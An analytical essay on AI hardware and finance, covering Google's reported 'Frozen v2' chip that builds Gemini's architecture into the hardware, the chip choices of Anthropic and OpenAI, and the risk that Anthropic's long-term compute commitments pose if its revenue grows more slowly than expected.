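Google has considered fixing either a model's parameters or only its architecture in a chip, according to The Information's *Google Plans New 'Frozen' Chip to Run Its AI Models*, which drew on two people with direct knowledge of the project. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, led the original design, which would have built a Gemini model's parameters into the chip. Google set that design aside because a chip tied to one version of Gemini would have gone out of date too quickly.

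The replacement, informally called Frozen v2, would build part of Gemini's architecture into the hardware but still let Google load new parameters. Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture* explains that a TPU spends time during each request determining how to run the model. Frozen v2 would have some of those decisions built in, so it could take fewer steps and move less data. Google's engineers project that it could serve six to ten times as many tokens per unit of power as the newest TPUs, and Google hopes to deploy it as early as 2028.

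That projection is ambitious. If accelerators spend 90% of their energy moving data, eliminating all data movement would make them ten times as efficient. Frozen v2 would still have to move its parameters, which aren't part of the wiring, so its gain from this source alone should be smaller. Newer manufacturing or more memory on the chip could supply the rest. The advantage also depends on which TPU the engineers compared it with. If they used today's, and TPUs become twice as efficient by 2028, Frozen v2 would be three to five times as efficient as the TPUs Google could buy instead.

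Even so, a gain of that size would matter to a company that is short of capacity, and Google Cloud has been so short that it has turned away outside customers. If Google moved a tenth of a data centre's fixed electricity supply from TPUs to chips that produce six times as many tokens per unit of power, the centre's total output would rise by 50%. With chips that produce ten times as many, it would rise by 90%.

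The new design also lasts longer, because Google could retrain Gemini every few months and keep using the same chips until it changed the architecture. If a chip takes 18 months to develop and the architecture stays the same for three years, Google gets 18 months of use. If the architecture lasts only two years, it gets six months, and the chip needs ten times the output per dollar of a general accelerator to justify its cost. Google reportedly hasn't decided how much of the architecture to fix in hardware. Fixing more should save more energy but makes it more likely that a later improvement to Gemini won't run on the chip.

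Google plans to make far fewer Frozen chips than TPUs and views this generation partly as a trial run for more specialised chips. It has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028, when Frozen v2 might arrive. The Decoder, in *Google's "Frozen v2" chip reportedly bakes Gemini's architecture directly into silicon*, expects Google to keep the chip for its own use, where it could help Google undercut OpenAI and Anthropic. Google hasn't confirmed the project, and its spokesperson told The Information that not every project goes into production.

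### What OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen

Anthropic has spread its work over several kinds of general accelerator. Claude Fable 5 runs on GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, according to Techzine, and AMD has announced that Anthropic will also deploy AMD's MI450 GPUs. Supporting several chips takes extra software work, but it lets a company short of computing capacity buy from any supplier that has some to sell.

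Anthropic's costs help explain why it has stayed with general chips. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of its computing budget in the first half of 2026. If hardwired chips had done half of that work at a tenth of the cost, they would have cut the total bill by about 12% at most. They couldn't have helped with most of the rest, because models under development change constantly. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model's parameters change after each round of attempts. A chip with fixed parameters would be out of date after the first round, though a chip like Frozen v2 could load the new ones.

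OpenAI has specialised a little more, using GPUs for most of its work and Cerebras chips for customers who want very fast answers. In the summer of 2026 it offered selected customers a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that generates up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras chips, up to ten times as fast as elsewhere. By November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2. A Cerebras chip can load a newer model, but a chip with GPT-5.6 Sol's parameters built into its circuits could run only that model.

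OpenAI also announced in October 2025 that it was designing its own accelerator with the chip company Broadcom. Techzine expects this chip, and one that Anthropic is working towards, to be suited to language models. Either lab could still be free to change its models completely, as Google does with its TPUs. The main difference from buying GPUs would then be that the lab no longer pays for features it doesn't use, or for Nvidia's profit margin.

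Extra speed also has limited value because agents spend part of their time waiting for other software. An agent that writes 10,000 tokens and calls 20 tools one after another, at half a second each, spends 10 seconds waiting for the tools, however fast it generates the tokens.

| Writing speed | Time spent writing | Time waiting for tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 tokens a second | 133 seconds | 10 seconds | 143 seconds |
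| 750 tokens a second | 13 seconds | 10 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 17,000 tokens a second | 0.6 seconds | 10 seconds | 10.6 seconds |

Increasing the writing speed from 75 to 750 tokens a second makes the whole job about six times as fast. A further 23-fold increase, to 17,000, only halves the remaining time. For this kind of work, a reprogrammable fast-serving chip therefore provides most of the benefit. Hardwired chips have a clearer advantage when a model writes a lot and rarely has to wait, or when the software needs an answer within milliseconds.

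### Whether specialised chips show that a lab expects slower progress

Techzine mentions a suspicion that AI companies are turning to specialised chips because they privately doubt that models will keep improving. A lab that expected language models to reach their limit would concentrate on running them cheaply, and it could build a model into silicon without worrying that a better one would soon replace it. Investors who value labs for their growth would want to know if labs had these doubts.

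The inference is reasonable for chips that hold a flagship model's parameters. To break even, these chips need a 15-fold advantage if the lab replaces the model after six months, but only a 2.7-fold advantage if it keeps the model for two years. A lab that ordered many of them would lose a lot of money if it released a much better model a few months later.

Choosing a chip like Frozen v2, which fixes the architecture, is much weaker evidence of how fast a lab expects its models to improve, because models can become far more capable without a change in architecture. Labs can improve a model with better data or more reinforcement learning without changing the number or order of its calculations. They may have to change the architecture if they want a larger model or a more efficient kind of attention. A lab that fixes its architecture therefore reveals something about where it expects improvement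 to come from.

A shortage of computing capacity gives a lab a reason to buy specialised chips even if it expects models to keep improving. Taalas's chips use an older manufacturing process and none of the stacked memory that is in short supply, so they could add to a lab's capacity without taking components away from its GPUs. The 2026 shortage better explains an order for delivery in a few months than it explains Google's Frozen v2, which arrives in 2028 and would help only if the shortage lasted or returned. If Google expects that, its expectation fits growing demand for AI at least as well as it fits a plateau in capability.

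Labs also sell small models for simple, repetitive work, and might hardwire one of these into a chip while replacing their flagships as often as they do now. They might also expect models to last longer for political reasons. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed could extend a flagship's life from six months to eight or nine. If the chip is ready two months after the model, the advantage it needs would then fall from 15 times to between 8.6 and 10.

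Faster progress could make specialised chips more attractive rather than less, if AI also speeds up chip design, as Futurum expects. Suppose progress cuts the life of a flagship model from 12 months to six, but also cuts the time to make a chip from 18 months to three. A chip hardwired for that model would previously have arrived six months after the model was replaced. Now it would have three months of use, though that is still too short for most purposes.

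A chip purchase is weaker evidence that a lab expects a plateau if a lab expecting rapid progress would also be likely to make it. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab expects a plateau. If such a lab would buy architecture-specific chips 80% of the time, and a lab expecting rapid progress would buy them 60% of the time, a purchase raises the outsider's estimate only to 36%. For a large order of chips that hold a flagship model's parameters, the probabilities might be 30% for a lab expecting a plateau and 3% for one expecting rapid progress, so an order would raise the estimate to 81%. These inputs are guesses, but quite different guesses would still leave a large gap between the two results.

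No leading lab has announced an order of the more revealing kind. Google came closest with the first Frozen design but reportedly dropped it because it expected to replace the model too soon. That is modest evidence that people at Google expect Gemini to keep changing, though a new version could be cheaper to run or give better-informed answers without being much more capable.

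## Long-term computing contracts and the risk of slower growth

Whichever chips a lab uses, it has to reserve them long before it knows how much its customers will buy. Anthropic arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, and some of its contracts for power and buildings last 20 years. It often has to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it, so its computing bill stays the same if revenue grows more slowly than expected.

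### What Anthropic owes, and when

Anthropic's compute commitments totaled $900.9 billion in its amended share filing of November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most press reports give lower totals because they are older or leave something out. For example, Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) adds $417 billion of signed deals to an estimated $125 to $150 billion for Google chips from 2028 to 2031. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) warns that the measures in the filing overlap, so readers can't simply add them together.

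| Total | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Cloud capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and smaller providers | Kahn |
| $542 to $567 billion | Signed deals plus the estimate for 2028 to 2031 | Forlini |
| $630 billion | Seven contracts for cloud services and equipment leases | Tully |
| Up to $750 billion | The $475 billion plus chip leases | Kahn |
| About $800 billion | Compute commitments in the October filing | Mowshowitz |
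| $900.9 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after September | EconoTimes |

Some of these commitments are much firmer than others. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) reports that about half of the $900.9 billion is estimated payments on leases that had not yet started. Anthropic can terminate some of these leases, and others depend on the landlord getting financing or permits.

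AIStockWire counts $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable. They include minimum payments to three cloud companies, which Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists:

- Google: $121.3 billion, from April 2026 to July 2033
- Amazon: $110.0 billion, from May 2026 to April 2036
- Microsoft: $44.9 billion, from November 2026 to June 2033

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. It can leave any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches the agreement and doesn't fix the breach, but it can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. The other $165 billion of non-cancellable contracts is probably mostly five-year leases of Google's TPUs through Broadcom. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, puts those leases at about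 $161 billion.

Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' figures. Nearly all of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. The payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, and about $30 billion a year after that. At its October run rate of $80 billion, Anthropic's revenue would not cover the $117 billion annual payments, even if the company had no other expenses.

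### Customers with shorter contracts

Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to pay its suppliers. Kahn reports that Anthropic had $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of June. That is about seven weeks of sales at October's run rate, and it would cover 15% of the computing payments due in the 12 months after September. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

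The company has tried to narrow the gap by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts. This makes revenue more certain but reduces the margin. Customers also have good reason to refuse, since a rival may release a better model within months and they would want to be free to switch.

Anthropic's customers can leave, but those it had a year ago now spend about nine times as much as they did then. They stayed while its models were among the best available, however. If its models were no longer among the best, customers would have the most reason to leave just when its long-term computing contracts became dangerous.

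### OpenAI's changing plans

OpenAI's planned computing spending has gone down and then up. In November 2025, Sam Altman said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, it told investors its target was around $600 billion by 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that a July presentation put spending at $856 billion from 2026 to 2030.

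Stan cautions that the July figure covers "computing power and infrastructure" while the February one covered only compute, so part of the increase may come from a change in definition. The periods also differ. The 2025 figure averages $175 billion a year, the February target about $120 billion if it covers five years, and the July plan $171 billion. The July plan therefore brings OpenAI almost back to the 2025 annual rate, which it seemed to have abandoned.

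These are plans, and OpenAI has signed contracts for somewhat less. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in signed contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. It is unclear how much OpenAI could cancel, because the public documents give no cancellation terms for $688 billion of the total.

The July presentation forecasts that revenue will rise from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 77% a year. If growth is steady, five-year revenue would total about $760 billion, less than the computing bill. OpenAI expects to use up $278 billion of cash over the period, and its partners are to finance much of the construction.

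OpenAI's computing plans therefore assume much faster growth than its valuation requires. If a quarter of revenue becomes profit, the $1.25 trillion valuation requires revenue to grow 29% a year for ten years. At that pace, OpenAI's annualized revenue would be about $140 billion in late 2030. Its shareholders could still earn their 12% a year, but OpenAI would have less than half the revenue it was counting on to pay for its computing.

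### How much capacity to order

A lab must choose how much computing capacity to reserve before it knows how much it will need. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many will sell and can't return the unsold ones.

Suppose a dollar of capacity brings in two dollars of revenue if customers want it and is worthless if they don't. One more dollar of capacity then gains the lab a dollar or loses it a dollar. The lab should keep ordering as long as the gain is more likely than the loss, so the best order is large enough to cover demand with 50% probability. More generally:

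best probability of covering demand = (p − c) ÷ (p − s)

Here p is the revenue from a unit of capacity, c is its cost, and s is what the lab can recover from a unit it doesn't need. If unused capacity keeps half its value, s is 0.5 and the answer is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 67%. The lab should order more because it loses less on each unit it doesn't need.

The result depends heavily on p, and Anthropic's accounts support very different values for it. The company earned $1.72 for each dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter, which gives 42% if unused capacity is worthless. But that spending includes all computing for development. In the first half of the year, Anthropic earned about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers, which gives 85% on the same assumption. A lab that turns customers away should use a value closer to $6.80, at least for the capacity it would use to serve them.

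The option of renting at short notice, by contrast, favors committing to less capacity in advance. If a lab can always rent extra capacity for $1.50 a unit instead of $1, underestimating demand costs it only 50 cents per unit, because it still serves the customer. The best probability of having enough contracted capacity then drops from 50% to 33%. Anthropic rented this way in the third quarter, but it couldn't be sure of finding capacity when it needed it.

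In the basic model, every lost dollar also counts the same, which isn't realistic for a company that can go bankrupt. According to EconoTimes, Amodei said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that buying too little could send customers to competitors and buying too much could leave the company unable to pay. Anthropic therefore plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, which it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. A lab planning this way could still order enough for the median forecast, provided it could pay its bills at the 10th percentile.

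### Being wrong by a year

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that a lab that bought enough computing for continued tenfold growth could go bankrupt if its forecast was off by a year.

Suppose a lab expects $300 billion of revenue and commits to $150 billion of computing. If the forecast is right, half of its revenue is left after computing costs. If revenue is only $200 billion, a quarter is left. If other expenses take a quarter of revenue in both cases, the lab's profit margin falls from 25%, the figure in the earlier valuation examples, to zero. At $120 billion of revenue, the lab loses $30 billion before other expenses.

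These are large shortfalls, but a one-year delay is enough to cause them. A lab with $200 billion of revenue that expected 50% growth, and got none for a year, would be in the first position. A lab with $120 billion that expected revenue to grow two and a half times would be in the second. If a lab commits half of its expected revenue and growth arrives a year late, then

share of revenue left after computing = 1 − g ÷ 2

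where g is the factor by which it expected to grow. The bankers' forecast of $190 to $200 billion for Anthropic in 2028 implies that revenue nearly doubles each year. At that rate, a year's delay leaves almost nothing after computing costs. The faster a lab expects to grow, the more dangerous a small error in timing becomes.

The following table is a rough test based on Anthropic's actual commitments. In this scenario, the company pays the full $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 and buys no other computing. Other expenses are 27% of revenue, about the same share as in the third quarter on the adjusted figures, and revenue starts from the $80 billion run rate.

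| Revenue from October 2026 | Total revenue to end of 2030 | Left after computing and other expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 35% a year | $688 billion | $51 billion |
| Stays flat | $340 billion | −$203 billion |
| Halves every two years | $178 billion | −$322 billion |
| Halves every year | $109 billion | −$372 billion |

Anthropic has roughly $210 billion in cash to put toward these losses. If its revenue stayed flat, it could make every payment due through the end of 2030, but it would then have almost no cash left and about $449 billion still to pay.

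The earlier guess was that growth would be 35% a year if models stopped improving across the industry but customers kept finding uses for existing ones. At that rate, Anthropic could meet its commitments but would keep only about 7% of its revenue as profit until 2030. The $760 billion estimate of its value was based on a profit margin of 25% by the fifth year, which is still possible because payments under existing contracts fall sharply after 2030.

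The last two rows show a lab that stops improving its models while its competitors continue. In both, Anthropic would run out of cash during 2029. The earlier estimates of $50 billion to $86 billion for such a business left out the computing contracts. With them included, the shares might be worth nothing unless suppliers agreed to accept less. They might well agree, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft are shareholders in Anthropic and would probably prefer a smaller payment to a bankrupt customer.

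### Which defences depend on other labs

A lab can switch computing capacity from development to serving customers. Serving took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026, so switching the rest to serving could support nearly four times as much use. This would work well if capability stopped improving across the industry and demand kept growing, because the lab would no longer need most of its development capacity. It would be a poor choice for a lab that had fallen behind its competitors, because that lab would have fewer customers and would need the development capacity to catch up.

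Exit clauses work in either case, because they don't depend on anyone else wanting the capacity. Anthropic's May 2026 contract with SpaceX is the clearest example. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is firmly committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time. According to Forlini, later deals with SpaceX have raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, but they may have different terms.

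SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic in AI, can also end the contract. It would have the most reason to do so when computing is scarce, which is also when Anthropic would struggle most to replace the capacity. The clause therefore protects Anthropic against weak demand but leaves it somewhat more exposed to a shortage.

Across all suppliers, AIStockWire classes $218 billion of Anthropic's contracts as partly cancellable. That is less than half of the amount Anthropic can't cancel.

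Anthropic also delays part of the decision by reserving buildings first and chips later. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost, so a lab that has committed only to the building can still avoid most of the expense. This protects Anthropic against slower growth of either kind, if it notices the slowdown before ordering the chips. But the building and its power supply are still long commitments. Some of Anthropic's power contracts require it to pay for 20 years and cover fuel costs without limit, while its chip leases last five years.

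Using several suppliers protects Anthropic more against supply problems than against weak demand. Because Claude runs on several kinds of chip, Anthropic can move work to another supplier if one delivers late or raises its prices. But if customers leave, Anthropic still owes every supplier the minimum payments.

The resale value of spare capacity depends most on what happens to other labs. If Anthropic had found itself with spare capacity in the third quarter, it could probably have rented it out for more than it paid, because companies without long contracts were paying high prices. In the ordering formula, s would then be greater than c, and a lab could order as much as it liked without risk. But if progress stalled across the industry and demand also disappointed, every lab would have spare capacity at once, and few buyers would want it.

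In the formula, s should therefore be the price the lab could get for capacity when it doesn't need it, which may be far below today's price. If half of all shortfalls affect only one lab, which can recover 90% of its costs, and half affect the whole industry, when the lab can recover only 10%, the average recovery is 50% and the formula still gives 67%. But an industry-wide shortfall is much worse than the average, because the lab loses 90% of what it spent on unused capacity when investors are least willing to lend.

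### What capacity and borrowing cost

The best recent evidence on rental prices is the $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent in the third quarter on computing rented at short notice. The company didn't say how much more it paid than under its long contracts, but a premium of 13% would account for the quarter's entire operating loss of $567 million.

High short-term prices show that capacity was scarce in 2026, but they are weak evidence of what it will be worth in 2029. Much of the new capacity will arrive by then, and newer chips will compete with the old ones. If chips' output per dollar doubled every two years, a four-year-old chip could rent for only a quarter of its original price in a market without shortages. This could happen even if models stopped improving, because chips could still improve.

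How long AI chips last in practice is still uncertain. In 2025, Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five and gave the pace of AI development as a reason. Anthropic's chip leases also run for five years.

The financing of these leases shows that lenders wanted protection against the chips losing value. A separate company buys Google's TPUs with borrowed money and leases them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a plan for that company to issue about $6 billion and $25 billion of senior notes, which it would repay first, and $4.5 billion of riskier notes. Broadcom would support the value of the chips behind the senior notes. Cape Fear Advisors puts Broadcom's guarantee at $29 billion of about $35 billion in debt, so lenders were willing to rely on the chips and Anthropic's rent alone for only about a sixth of the money.

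Borrowing is expensive for Anthropic. Blackstone's funds reportedly wanted a yield of more than 10% on $9 billion of chip debt, over five percentage points more than ten-year government bonds yielded. 吕 attributes such rates to investors becoming more careful as AI companies try to raise a lot of money at once.

Broadcom also lends to Anthropic directly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement that lets Anthropic pay up to $42 billion of chip rent with notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during the contract's "Breach Period". Anthropic doesn't pay the interest as it accrues, so the debt grows every quarter. After five years, a dollar of unpaid rent becomes $1.56 at 9% and $1.90 at 13%.

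Forlini and Parekh seem to roughly agree on what the leases cost. Forlini puts Anthropic's payments on five-year chip leases at $125.2 billion excluding interest. If Parekh's figure of $161 billion covers the same leases with interest, and Anthropic pays in equal instalments, the difference implies an interest rate of 9 to 10%.

For OpenAI, the best evidence is how much risk its partners will accept. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that in August Nvidia reduced a proposed guarantee for a site in Ohio from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion. Oracle, however, announced in November that it had raised all the money it needed to fulfil its OpenAI contract. That makes the capacity more likely to exist, but OpenAI's ability to pay for it still depends on its revenue.

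### Whether commitments press labs to keep improving

Labs signed these contracts partly because they expected better models to bring in more revenue, and they may now need better models to make the payments. If so, a lab that would otherwise slow development might not be able to afford to.

A computing bill that a lab owes in any case can still affect its decisions if the lab might run out of money. Suppose slowing down would cost it $20 billion of profit. It loses that $20 billion whether the bill is $50 billion or $150 billion, so economists would argue that the bill shouldn't affect the decision. That holds for a company with plenty of money, but for one that might run out, the same loss could be the difference between an unprofitable year and bankruptcy.

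Contracts also leave a lab with capacity it has already paid for. In the third quarter of 2026, a 90-day halt to all of Anthropic's development would have left up to $7 billion of computing without its intended use. At the average rate for late 2027 to 2030, the figure would be about $21 billion if the split between serving and development stayed the same. These are upper limits because the lab could use some of that capacity for customers or safety research. The wait Amodei has proposed is also much narrower than a complete halt.

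Some of Anthropic's financing rewards growth more directly. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, though Anthropic has blacked out the targets in the public version of the contract. Such terms give a lab a reason to increase its sales, which it could do through advertising, better products or more salespeople. It would need to improve its models to meet the targets only if those methods weren't enough, and OpenAI's lack of growth in the autumn suggests they may not be.

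Anthropic's unwillingness to slow down unilaterally isn't good evidence of pressure from long-term contracts, because a lab without them would also lose customers if it stopped while rivals continued. Showing that the labs with the largest commitments release models fastest wouldn't be enough either, because labs that expect rapid progress have reason both to sign larger contracts and to plan more releases.

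Better evidence would come from changes in a lab's commitments that were unrelated to its own expectations. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies would arrive late. If the delay lets a lab cancel part of a contract, researchers could check whether the lab then tests its models for longer and delays releases more readily when problems appear. They would have to account for the lost capacity, which would also slow development. Internal documents would be more direct evidence, particularly any in which managers cited a payment deadline or revenue target as a reason to release a model early.
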